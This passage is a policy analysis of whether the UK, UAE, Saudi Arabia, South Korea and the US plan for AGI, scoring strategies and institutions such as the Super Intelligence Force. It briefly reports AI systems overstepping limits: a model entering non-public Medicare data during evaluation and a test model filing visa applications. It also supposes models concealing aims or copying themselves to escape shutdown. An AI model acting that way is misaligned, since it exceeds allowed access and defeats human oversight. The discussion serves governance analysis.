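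GO-Science does not estimate how likely any scenario is. It says that AGI could arrive before 2030 if current methods continue to scale, or much later if they have fundamental limits. It also advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI, because experts disagree about its definition and AI could transform society before reaching it. Ministers had made much the same point in 2021. The advice is useful for anyone who would otherwise wait for an official announcement of AGI before acting, but it is a poor reason to ignore the Take-Off scenario. That scenario depends on particular abilities, such as automated research and deception, which officials can test for without first defining AGI.

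The authors suggest three exercises:

1. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to find the steps that would lead there.
2. In stress testing, they check an existing policy against all five scenarios and repair it where it fails.
3. In the third exercise, they introduce a shock. One example is that the safety checks agreed with leading companies stop working because nobody can test a general system in every possible use.

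GO-Science leaves British policy out of the scenarios so that departments can test their own policies against them. It also tells departments to ask how they would know which future was approaching and what they would need to measure. These are the right questions for setting triggers, but GO-Science leaves departments to answer them.

The health department has already tried the method. It assumed high AI capability and tested its policies against the three most advanced scenarios, including Take-Off. It then extended each scenario further into the future and interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry. A department with no special interest in AGI was therefore planning for something like it. However, it reinterpreted "security" as whether rules could manage risk without harming competitiveness. That definition doesn't easily cover an AI system that conceals its aims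 from hospital managers, so the exercise may have prepared officials better for job losses and dependence on foreign suppliers than for loss of control.

The table compares the government's two policy documents with the scenarios.

| Document | Government policy? | Name | Definition | Date | Resources | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Strategy, 2021 | Yes | Pass | Fail | Fail | Narrow pass | Fail |
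| Response to the Action Plan, 2025 | Yes | Fail | Fail | Fail | Narrow fail | Fail |
| AI Scenarios 2030, 2026 | No | Pass | Narrow fail, because it has two | Narrow fail | Fail | Fail |

The scenarios deserve slightly higher scores, because they describe different levels of AI more fully than the American and Chinese plans do. A department could turn those descriptions into its own tests.

### Whether AGI dropped out of policy or moved

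The simplest reading of these documents is that AGI dropped out of British policy after 2021. The best evidence is that the government kept its horizon scanning function but replaced its purpose. The election is also an easy explanation. Labour ministers who had promised economic growth had little reason to repeat a Conservative sentence about non-aligned AGI, and in January 2026 they were still reporting progress against Clifford's plan in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026).

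On the other reading, the subject moved from strategy documents to specialists. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the institute's mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Such a move would make sense, because models change every few months and technical judgements about them would soon be out of date in a strategy that ministers rewrite every few years. Clifford had also probably thought about AGI before he left it out, given his part in the Bletchley summit.

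The second reading better explains where the expertise went. By 2026, British officials evidently knew far more about advanced AI than they had in 2021 and had written a detailed account of how people might lose control of it. But the first reading is more accurate about commitments. Specialists can warn that a model has become dangerous, but only ministers or Parliament can decide in advance who may order a company to shut it down. The strategy, the response and the scenarios all leave that undecided.

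The scenarios could begin to close this gap. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wants departments to use them as a shared baseline for long-term planning, which would give the scenarios some practical influence despite the notice on the first page. It would be a good sign if a department published a contingency plan for Take-Off that named a responsible official and the event that would trigger it. A law giving the AI Security Institute or a minister power to act on a failed test would be better still.

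## The wording of Gulf strategies

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia wrote their national AI strategies before ChatGPT was released and still use them. Since then, state-owned funds in the Gulf have bought shares in American companies whose leaders forecast or openly seek superintelligence. A government might therefore be planning for AGI through its investments even if its strategy doesn't mention it.

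### Old strategies and newer documents

The UAE announced the vision behind its strategy in October 2017, according to the OECD's register entry, *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025). The UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* is undated, but it mentions courses starting in the last quarter of 2018 and plans for a summit in 2019, so it probably dates from late 2018. In 2024 the federal AI office added a charter on developing and using AI, and in January 2025 it published a white paper in Arabic. That month Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, launched a digital strategy for 2025 to 2027.

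The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) published the kingdom's *National Strategy for Data & AI* in October 2020. Its targets run to 2030, but its timetable ended in 2025, and the drafters expected a new strategy only after 2030. Official accounts from 2026 mention no successor. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia designates 2026 as the Year of AI* still describes the 2020 strategy, with its six pillars, as the national one. According to the Saudi newspaper *Okaz*, SDAIA's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, spoke in February 2026 of a strategy with three pillars (people, infrastructure and governance), but this may just be a shorter description of the same policy.

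The six pillars of Qatar's 2019 AI strategy are education, data, employment, business, research and ethics, none of which is about AGI. *Positioning the GCC in the AI Race* (Rudigier, Sen and Huangfu, 2025) compares Qatar with its two larger neighbours on policy, investment and talent. Gulf governments usually describe their own progress in the same terms.

### Searching in English and Arabic

The usual Arabic term for AGI is *al-dhaka al-istinai al-amm* (الذكاء الاصطناعي العام). The last word means "general" or "public", and without vowel marks it looks the same as the word for "year". Saudi Arabia's name for 2026, the "Year of Artificial Intelligence", uses the same words in a different order, so searching for the words separately can produce false matches for AGI. In *Okaz*'s report of Al-Ghamdi's speech, forms of the last word in the term occur three times, twice meaning "year" and once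 in the phrase "public trust". A search for the exact phrase finds no mention of AGI in the speech.

Neither the UAE nor the Saudi strategy mentions AGI, superintelligence or an obvious synonym. The Arabic white paper from the UAE AI office opens with the more dramatic claim that AI is launching a new phase of human civilisation, but it is about how to redesign public and private services.

### What the UAE means by being prepared

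The UAE strategy opens by quoting the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, who wants his country to be "the world's most prepared country for artificial intelligence". In the foreword, the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, explains that this means "proactively changing the world first", by which he means adopting AI early. The strategy's eight objectives therefore cover topics such as a national AI brand, pilot projects, training and data.

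The strategy's economic forecast takes little account of future improvements in AI. It estimates that AI could add 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) to output, an increase of 26 per cent, if every industry automated as fully as the technology of the time allowed. The plan runs to 2031, but this estimate treats AI as if it would stay at its 2018 level. The strategy also forecasts that automation will affect almost 300,000 jobs in government and administration, about 125,000 of them held by UAE nationals. It acknowledges that the job forecasts could be wrong because working practices differ between countries and the region's population is young, but it does not consider that AI might learn to do the remaining work.

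Two phrases in the UAE strategy are less relevant to AGI than they appear. "Human control" refers to people's choices about AI policy, not to control over AI systems. The country's AI and Blockchain Council is to review "global risks from AI" along with the best foreign laws. That review could have covered loss of control, but the strategy doesn't specify the risks. It also says that AI policy discussions can easily fall into "implausible science fiction". British ministers made a similar concession in 2021 but added that the government should take AGI seriously anyway.

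The newer Emirati documents add rules for using AI and targets for adopting it. Fast Company Middle East's *UAE launches AI charter to lead in artificial intelligence by 2031* describes the charter's focus as safety, privacy and the integration of advanced models. The charter's twelve principles include human oversight and "peaceful coexistence with AI", which is about protecting people's wellbeing and rights rather than living alongside a superintelligence. In its 2025–2027 strategy, Abu Dhabi committed 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to becoming the world's first government to run on AI throughout. Its announced targets include more than 200 AI tools and complete use of a state-controlled cloud. These targets measure how much officials use AI, as China's "AI Plus" targets do for the whole economy.

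The National's *Sheikh Mohammed reveals new AI strategy for streamlining services* (2025) reports that a National Artificial Intelligence System was to become an advisory member of the UAE cabinet in January 2026. It would have no vote or direct control over anything, so it would not meet the 2023 British discussion paper's condition for catastrophe, which was that an AI system controls something important. However, ministers who often follow its advice could come to depend on it without deciding to. A rule on when they must get a second opinion from people would be a simple precaution.

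### Saudi Arabia's study of AGI

The Saudi strategy of 2020 gives even less attention to advanced AI than the Emirati one. It calls data "the oil of the 21st century" and treats AI mainly as a way to refine it. Its targets for 2030 are about 15,000 AI and data specialists, 300 start-ups and 75 billion riyals ($20 billion) of investment. It lists data protection, automation and cybersecurity as challenges.

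SDAIA has since published a study called *Foresight on the Governance of Artificial General Intelligence*. Alriyadh Daily's summary, *SDAIA Study Discloses Revolution of Artificial General Intelligence*, gives no date for the study, but SDAIA must have finished it after January 2025 because it discusses OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, which was announced that month. The study distinguishes between narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. It reports that some experts expect AGI by 2030 and others between 2040 and 2060, and that no country has rules specifically for AGI. According to Leaders MENA, the study defines AGI as AI that can do intellectual tasks at a human level. This definition doesn't specify which people the AI must match or on how many tasks.

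SDAIA is powerful, since the crown prince chairs it and the 2020 strategy gives it the job of setting the national agenda. But its AGI study has modest standing, because it binds nobody and SDAIA publishes others like it. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority released report on agentic AI technologies* (2025) records one from August 2025 on AI agents. The AGI study is still good evidence that Saudi officials have thought about the subject. So is SDAIA's part in drafting the International AI Safety Report for a second year, which Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

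If SDAIA wanted to turn the study into policy, the national AI risk framework it introduced in July 2026 would have been an obvious place to do so. According to LexisNexis' *Saudi Arabia national AI risk management framework launched* (2026), an organisation identifies its risks, scores each by likelihood and impact, treats them and monitors them. SDAIA acknowledges that AI systems can behave unpredictably and are hard to interpret, but the worked example is a government body that uses AI for internal reports. The summary doesn't mention AGI. The scoring method would also be hard to apply to AGI, because experts dispute how likely people are to lose control of it. An official could move that risk far down the list by entering "very unlikely" without any new evidence.

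### A national goal of AGI by 2050

Another Saudi agency has set a date for building AGI, which no government in the preceding sections has done. In February 2025 the acting head of the Research, Development and Innovation Authority, Mohammed Alotaibi, presented three "moonshot" goals at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. Middle East AI News' *AGI by 2050 tops Saudi R&D goals* (2025) lists them as five "cognitive" cities by 2040, a reliable large-scale quantum computer by 2045 and "aligned" AGI by 2050. The goals are part of a framework for guiding the kingdom's research.

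The word "aligned" makes safety part of the goal, so a Saudi laboratory that built an AGI nobody could control would have failed. However, the goal covers only an AGI that Saudi Arabia builds itself. If the earlier forecasts in SDAIA's study are right, somebody else will have AGI by 2030, and the kingdom will have to deal with it for twenty years before its own is due. The 2050 date is therefore a deadline for Saudi researchers and is little evidence of when officials expect AGI to arrive.

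Saudi Arabia's AGI goal has apparently reached at least one university under another description. IAU, a public university in Dammam, chose ten research priorities for 2025 to 2030, under four headings that closely match the national research areas listed in The National's *Saudi Arabia outlines new plan for research development and innovation* (2022). One priority is to create, by 2050, a safe AI that can learn and works autonomously for people's benefit. Given the date and the neighbouring goal of five cognitive cities, this is almost certainly the AGI goal. A search for "AGI" would miss this wording, although it describes the system rather better than the official version does.

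Alotaibi announced no budget or institute for AGI. Saudi Arabia has promised to spend 2.5 per cent of its economic output a year on research and innovation by 2040, but this covers many fields, from genetic therapies to renewable energy.

| Document | Standing | Name | Definition | Date | Resources | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE strategy to 2031, about 2018 | National policy | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
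| Saudi data and AI strategy, 2020 | National policy | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Saudi research goal, 2025 | Research agenda | Pass | Fail | Narrow fail | Narrow fail | Fail |
| SDAIA's study of AGI, 2025 or later | Study | Pass | Fail | Narrow pass, for reporting other people's ranges | Fail | Fail |

### Shares and data centres

Abu Dhabi set up MGX, an AI investment company, in March 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 and a $6 billion round that December for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic. These totals include all investors, and the companies did not publish MGX's share. MGX was also one of the four initial funders of Stargate, which plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years.

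Stargate UAE, a related project in Abu Dhabi, was announced in May 2025. The local technology group G42 is building a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, inside a campus planned for five gigawatts. The partners scheduled the first 200 megawatts, 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity, for 2026.

Saudi Arabia launched its own AI company, Humain, the same month. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns it, and the crown prince chairs it. Humain ordered 18,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips for its first phase and aims to have about 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. It invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026. Qatar's sovereign fund has also bought shares in Anthropic.

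The Saudi press treats such spending as a sign that the country is ready. The title of the state news agency's September 2026 article in Arab News makes this argument: *PIF accelerates Saudi Arabia’s global AI leadership through strategic investments and infrastructure*. *Superintelligent AI is coming and Saudi Arabia is ready*, also in Arab News, extends the claim to superintelligence, which it says could arrive in under five years if technology leaders are right.

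### Whether an investor is a planner

The investments are arguably a kind of plan, since governments can write anything in a strategy but are unlikely to spend billions of dollars without some belief about the future. SDAIA's study treats Stargate this way, counting its $500 billion as money for developing AGI. MGX's chairman is also the national security adviser, so what he learns about AI companies as an investor could reach the people who would handle an emergency.

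An investor can act on a much lower chance of AGI than a planner can. Suppose a fund pays $1 billion for shares that will be worth $20 billion if the company builds AGI and nothing if it doesn't. The fund breaks even on average if the chance of AGI is 5 per cent, so a minister who thinks AGI very unlikely could still approve the purchase. In reality the shares would keep some value without AGI, because the companies already sell popular products, so the break-even chance is below 5 per cent.

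Investors and planners also care about different futures. Shares in an AI company pay out if the company succeeds and the world stays stable enough for people to spend the money. They are worthless if AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, so a fund that wants to maximise its returns has little reason to study that outcome. Even a fund that was certain superintelligence was coming might therefore do nothing to prepare for the risks. A government has to study them because it is responsible for its people however its investments perform.

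Gulf governments also have simpler reasons to invest in AI, which would hold even if it never got much better than it is now. CSIS's *Saudi Vision 2030 at Ten* (2026) explains that the kingdom's long-term programme is meant to reduce its dependence on oil, and that the 2026 Iran war, which closed the Strait of Hormuz, made Gulf leaders more determined to diversify. When Al-Ghamdi mentioned Humain in India, he presented its data centres as a way to help many sectors adopt AI.

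The investments could still help if AGI took over most paid work. Wages would then fall, and the owners of AI companies would probably collect much of the income. A state with a large stake in these companies could pass some of this income on to its citizens, as Gulf states have long done with oil revenue. This would be valuable in the UAE, where, according to the 2031 strategy, about 70 per cent of working Emiratis have public-sector jobs, many of them in administrative work that is likely to be automated. However, none of the Gulf documents sets out such a scheme, and the benefit would depend on the companies succeeding and the state keeping its shares.

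Hosting data centres might give a government more direct power than owning shares does. The UAE could in principle cut the electricity to Stargate UAE if a model there began to act outside human direction. To rely on this, officials would need the right to do so under their agreements with OpenAI and Oracle, someone to give the order, and a way to detect the model's behaviour in time. The shutdown would also fail if the model had already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

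## Comparisons across many national strategies

More than 60 countries have a national AI strategy, so the plans of the United States, China, Britain, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are too small a sample to support claims about governments in general. Several research teams have compared far more strategies, but most studied economic priorities or styles of regulation, and only one set out to study AGI. South Korea's latest plan is a good test of how much these comparisons can miss.

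### What the coding schemes can detect

Researchers usually compare strategies by drawing up a list of categories and recording which ones each document covers. They can then group countries with similar profiles, but the results will leave out any subject that is not on the list.

In *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023) rated the strategies of 34 countries high, medium or low on six attributes, such as data management and public services, each with several components. For algorithmic management, they recorded whether the drafters discussed ethics, bias, transparency and trust, and they rated the United States high because its drafters discussed all four. AGI was not a separate component. A warning about it would most naturally have counted under "risks", a component of AI governance,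 which would not have distinguished it from a warning about faulty benefits software.

J. P. Singh, Amarda Shehu and their doctoral students used software to find the categories instead. Their 2023 report for the Stimson Center, another American think tank, covers 213 documents from 54 countries. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. The researchers choose the number of topics, and the software estimates each topic's words and its share of each document. Transport, education, data ethics and regulation stood out. This method avoids the bias of a list drawn up in advance, but a subject becomes a topic only if the documents discuss it at length. The few sentences on AGI in Britain's 2021 strategy would probably have been absorbed into a topic such as regulation.

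*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) examines whether the parts of a strategy fit together. It uses 12 codes for objectives, eight for foresight methods and ten for instruments, such as research funding and tax incentives. Each pair of codes scores from 0, if either is absent, to 3, if the drafters explain how the two work together. The most coherent strategies closely tie aims for economic competitiveness to funding. A common weakness is that ethical aims lack matching rules.

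These codes record the method a government uses but not its subject, so Britain's promises of horizon scanning for AI safety in 2021 and for public services in 2025 would get the same code. Azin and Zandhessami describe their sample as 15 to 20 strategies published between 2017 and 2025, but the 20 in their table all date from March 2017 to September 2021. Their study therefore can't show what governments have written since the release of ChatGPT.

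Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, use a more recent sample, the latest strategy from each of 56 countries. They score each text on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Because they don't rely on keywords, two governments can use different vocabulary and still get similar scores. They find that countries don't divide neatly into followers of an American, a European and a Chinese model. The United States shares a cluster with Bangladesh and Brazil, and China shares one with India and Japan.

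Under these eight themes, a plan to build AGI would presumably count as innovation and a warning about it as regulation. South Korea and Saudi Arabia fall into the same cluster, although Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy never mentions AGI and South Korea's latest plan would set up an institute to develop it. If Antoine and Chalmers used that Korean plan, their method groups together two very different positions on AGI. They acknowledge that their results depend heavily on which document they choose. They used the 2025 US AI Action Plan, and they write that the White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations would have put the United States elsewhere on their map.

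A sample that mixes old and new strategies can also hide a change. Suppose a researcher collects 20 strategies. Fifteen predate ChatGPT and don't mention AGI, while three of the five later ones do. The overall figure is 15 per cent, which suggests that governments ignore the subject. Separating the two periods would show a rise from zero to 60 per cent. Using each country's latest strategy doesn't solve this, because some governments haven't written a new one for years.

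### The Athens study of AI policy and AGI

In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) examined official documents from 11 countries and the European Union and report that none of them addresses AGI. Of all the comparative studies, theirs gives the most direct support to the claim that governments ignore the subject.

The researchers counted ten keywords, including "risk", "privacy", "liability" and "ethic", as a share of all the words in each country's documents. They conclude that risks, safety and ethics are the most important terms. The method could easily have found mentions of AGI, since Australia's lowest figure above zero is 0.006 per cent, or roughly one use in 17,000 words, but AGI was not one of the keywords. The claim about AGI therefore seems to rest on the researchers' own reading, and they do not list the synonyms they looked for.

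Their choice of documents is a bigger problem. It ranges from India's Information Technology Act of 2000, which could not be expected to mention AGI, to Chinese rules on AI weather services that took effect in June 2025. Many of the documents are laws or regulations rather than strategies. For Britain, the researchers chose the AI Opportunities Action Plan and a House of Lords bill, but left out the 2021 National AI Strategy, in which ministers wrote explicitly about AGI. For the United States, they chose two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. A different selection from the same governments could have reversed the finding for at least one of them.

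Koundouri and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may consider existing laws adequate for AGI, or may intend to write special laws once it exists. A simpler explanation for the term's absence is that many of the documents were about something else. Still, as of May 2025, a range of important AI rules apparently did not mention AGI by name. However, lawmakers can regulate very capable models under another name, as the EU's AI Act does with general-purpose models.

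The researchers are also encouraged that the number of academic papers on AI law is growing faster than the number on AGI. They base this on curves fitted to ten yearly totals. The curve for AI law has six adjustable coefficients, so its close fit is unsurprising and a poor guide to later years. Even if the trend continues, ministries do not have to follow what legal scholars publish.

| Study | Sample | Dates of the documents | Method | Could it detect AGI? |
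|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denford and colleagues | 34 countries | Up to 2023 | Ratings on six attributes | No separate category |
| Stimson Center | 213 documents from 54 countries | Up to 2023 | Topics found by software | Only if it filled many pages |
| Azin and Zandhessami | 20 strategies | 2017–2021 | Scores for links between 30 codes | No separate category |
| Antoine and Chalmers | 56 countries | Latest strategy of each | Scores on eight themes | No separate category |
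| Koundouri and colleagues | 11 countries and the EU | 2000–2025 | Ten keywords, and reading | Only by reading |

### South Korea's superintelligence institute

South Korean officials treated AGI as a research field before they planned an institute for it. In a 2024 initiative on AI and chips, the presidential advisory council on science and technology (PACST) listed "next-generation general AI (AGI)" among nine fields of technology and made it a medium- to long-term goal. As background, PACST wrote that a steep evolution towards AGI had begun. But it used the term loosely, giving examples such as "multimodal AGI" and "data-centric AGI", which sound more like improvements to the models of the time than like human-level AI.

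In February 2025 the South Korean government published a plan to build national AI capacity, *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안*. For the short term, it proposed a project to develop one of the world's best language models. Its long-term aim was AGI research worth one trillion won (about $700 million), as part of a search for core technologies beyond large language models.

The institute comes from South Korea's national AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). A presidential council released a draft in December 2025 that already included steps towards the institute (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea council identifies 98 top tasks in national AI action plan*). The council adopted the final version on 25 February 2026 (MLex, 2026, *South Korea council adopts final action plan to foster AI-led transformation*). It has 99 tasks and 326 recommendations. The plan names the ministries responsible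 and sets deadlines, about four-fifths of which fall in 2026, so outsiders can check progress more easily than with most strategies.

Task 13 of the South Korean plan is to found an institute, provisionally named the "National Superintelligence Research Institute", to develop AGI and other technologies that could change which countries lead in AI. The plan says that competition over AI models is turning into a contest for AGI, which it describes as AI that learns and reasons for itself and approaches human-level general intelligence. It criticizes Korean AGI research for being split into small, separate projects in public institutes, private laboratories and universities. The science ministry had until the end of June 2026 to plan the institute, including its funding, researchers, independence and any changes to the law, and until the end of the year to found it.

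Translation is less of a problem here than with the Chinese plans. The Korean word *beomyong* (범용), like the Chinese *tongyong*, means "general-purpose", and elsewhere it refers to ordinary general-purpose models. Task 13, however, adds the letters "AGI" and refers to human-level intelligence. The institute's name contains *chojineung* (초지능), the Korean word for superintelligence.

The Korean document justifies the institute partly by its account of what the United States is doing. It describes an American programme of shared research computing and work by the Pentagon's research arm as parts of an "AGI Manhattan Project", and then cites the Genesis Mission. Yet neither the American AI Action Plan nor the announced aim of the Genesis Mission mentions AGI. The Koreans may have read American intentions correctly even though the published texts don't state them, or they may have exaggerated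 the race to win support for the institute. When a government doesn't state its position on AGI, other governments have to guess, and they may plan for the most competitive possibility.

Task 13 has mixed results on the five tests:

- **Name:** pass.
- **Definition:** fail, because "human-level" doesn't specify which people the AI must match or on how many tasks.
- **Date:** fail. The year 2030 is the deadline for South Korea to become one of the world's top three countries in AI technology, not a forecast of AGI.
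- **Resources:** pass, more clearly than Britain's 2021 strategy. A ministry has a deadline for creating an office devoted to advanced AI such as AGI, although the task specifies no sum of money.
- **Response:** fail, because the ministry's instructions end with the founding of the institute. The drafters do not say what officials should do if the institute, or anybody else, succeeds in building AGI.

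Tasks 10 and 11 deal with dangers but don't mention AGI. According to task 10, AI agents decide and act by themselves, so errors or malicious manipulation could cause large-scale damage. Officials have until the end of 2026 to work out how to stop agents from malfunctioning, misusing their permissions or getting round policies. Task 11 requires the intelligence service to prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI could create. An agent getting round its operator's rules is a mild form of what could become loss of control in a more capable system. The institute would therefore need the results of task 10 more than most users of AI would, but task 13 doesn't make this connection.

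The science ministry returned to the subject on 27 August 2026 with a meeting on "the dawn of the AGI era", reported in Money Today's *AI resembling the number one in all fields is coming* (2026). The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called the AGI era "an inevitable future" and said it was time to consider the necessary technology, infrastructure and systems. Academics gave three talks:

1. An AI researcher wanted more computing power, data and training for Korean models. He also suggested that public bodies use these models and feed data back to improve them.
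2. A law professor argued that the country should decide in advance how to share the costs, responsibilities and benefits of AI.
3. A medical professor discussed changes in work, healthcare and education, and called for protection of young people's jobs.

According to this account, none of the talks was about AI that people cannot control. Money Today also reports a forecast by industry experts that AGI will arrive in the early to mid-2030s. The ministry has not included the forecast in the Action Plan, but it could pass the test on date by adding a sentence adopting it. Because the current plan ends in 2028, before AGI is forecast to arrive, the forecast also gives officials a reason to include a response in the next plan.

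### Japan, Singapore, France, Russia and the European Union

The comparative studies don't show whether five other governments name AGI in their current strategies. Azin and Zandhessami include Japan, Singapore and France, but use strategies from 2018 and 2019. Antoine and Chalmers group France with Germany and South Korea, and Japan and Singapore with China, based on themes that do not include AGI.

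Koundouri and colleagues' negative finding covers Japan, Russia and the EU. For Japan, however, they examined an interim report by government advisers and a bill on AI research and use. For the EU, they examined the AI Act rather than the AI Continent Action Plan, which is closer to a strategy. For Russia, they did examine the presidential decree that established the national strategy to 2030, along with its 2024 amendments. But they left Russia out of the keyword counts, and a reader looking for "AGI" could miss an older synonym such as "strong AI". This evidence is too weak to classify any of the five as ignoring AGI or as planning for it.

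### Whether governments in general ignore AGI

South Korea mentions AGI in its plans. Britain did so earlier, in 2021, and China's latest Five-Year Plan probably does too. Most national strategies quite likely don't mention AGI, since many predate ChatGPT, but none of these studies has shown this. There is better evidence that governments have not planned what to do when AGI arrives. None of the American, Chinese, British, Emirati or Saudi documents passes the test on response, and neither does South Korea's task 13.

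Governments described as ignoring AGI can have different attitudes toward it. Those that mention AGI may want to build it, expect it or fear it, and these attitudes lead to different policies.

| Treatment of AGI | Examples | What officials propose |
|---|---|---|
| Research target | Beijing city's measure 11; China's Five-Year Plan, if the term means AGI; the Saudi goal for 2050; South Korea's task 13 | New lines of research, and in South Korea an institute |
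| Forecast | The Saudi data authority's study; the South Korean meeting of August 2026 | In South Korea, better domestic models and changes to law, work, healthcare and education |
| Danger | Britain's 2021 strategy; the British government's 2026 scenarios | Horizon scanning, risk assessment, testing policies against scenarios |

Among these examples, AGI appears most often as a research target. The South Korean government evidently takes AGI seriously, but its institute will do little to protect people from it unless the staff also study how to control it. In 2021, British ministers asked officials to assess the danger of AGI but did not set out to build it. A survey that recorded only whether a strategy mentioned AGI would score South Korea and Britain the same.

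A better survey could use existing methods. Researchers could collect every national strategy published since the end of 2022 and search the original texts for AGI, superintelligence and their local synonyms. Two people could then read each passage and record whether the drafters treat AGI as a target, a forecast or a danger, and whether they assign an office, a sum of money or a trigger for action. Azin and Zandhessami already had two people code every document independently and measured how far they agreed. Coding older strategies the same way, but reporting them separately, could also show whether governments changed their approach after ChatGPT.

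## Laws, offices and budgets for AGI-level risks

None of the strategies examined so far passes the test on response, but a government may respond through its laws and offices instead. A parliament can give a regulator power over dangerous models even if no strategy mentions that power, and a small office with good researchers may prepare for AGI better than a long cabinet document does.

A government body dealing with AGI-level risks most needs the power to act without a developer's consent. Its officials can only advise unless they can restrict or stop a model, or compel a company to hand over information.

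When a rule takes effect matters almost as much. A rule that applies only once a model goes on sale would have missed some recent incidents, which happened before any release. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

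### A Pentagon committee that must consider AGI

Congress wrote AGI into American law in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy act. The act required the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast the progress of technologies that could lead to AGI, assess how far America's rivals are pursuing it, and draft a policy for how the Pentagon evaluates, adopts and governs systems more advanced than any it has now.

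The act requires no published output before the committee's report to Congress, which is due by 31 January 2027. An authorisation act doesn't itself supply money, so the committee depends on the Pentagon's ordinary funds.

This is closer to planning for AGI than anything in the AI Action Plan. Congress named AGI explicitly and assigned it to senior officials. The forecast could include a date, and the policy could include triggers. The renaming order doesn't affect this wording.

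The committee's reach is narrow, however. The deputy secretary can turn its advice into orders, but those orders would bind only the armed forces and, through contracts, their suppliers. If a company built an AGI and didn't sell it to the Pentagon, the committee could only warn people. Its members may also tend to see AGI mainly as a weapon that a rival might get first, which is a real danger but a different one from loss of control.

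### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026. It coordinates federal work on AI and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Jay Clayton chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

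The Force operates under the president's authority and a charter, which its members adopted on 15 October. Their report is due within 120 days of that date, so it should reach Trump by about 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says members agreed at the same meeting that the president's science advisers will write a separate report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last of these topics is the closest the Force has come to addressing loss of control. According to the White House's account, nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules.

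Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week the Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs.

It is hard to see what authority backs that threat. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter proposes examining whether companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. This implies that no general federal duty exists yet. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* adds that officials will rely mainly on the industry to manage risk and will look for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities.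 If no existing authority lets anybody stop a dangerous model, that instruction steers officials away from recommending a new one, which would be the most important recommendation they could make.

The 120-day report must cover standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible effects of too much regulation. Clayton expects safeguards to develop through dialogue, as he says they have in other industries. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, and he argued that being first would make the other risks easier to address. Being first may help with dangers from adversaries, but it would not obviously help with a model that escapes from an American company, since the leading developer would probably face that problem before anyone else.

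Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. The Force's term is short, but its charter allows an extension or a transfer of its work to an agency. A transfer could be the most useful outcome because a permanent agency could have its own staff and budget. The White House has announced neither for the Force.

Some of its leaders have more power in their own jobs than they have as a group. Ferguson's commission can sue companies that deceive the public, so it could act against a developer that broke a published safety promise. But it would be acting as a consumer regulator, probably months after the promise was broken.

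### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also announced an accord with the heads of leading AI companies. The companies agreed to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions of safety standards, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence’ Force On AI*. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, treats the accord as separate from the order, which binds federal agencies. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

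External audits could help a great deal if auditors saw the models that companies use internally, where automated AI research would appear first. But the accord lets companies limit what outside evaluators see or stop using evaluators, and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the accord. The group could at least publish what each company has done.

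### A testing centre with $10 million a year

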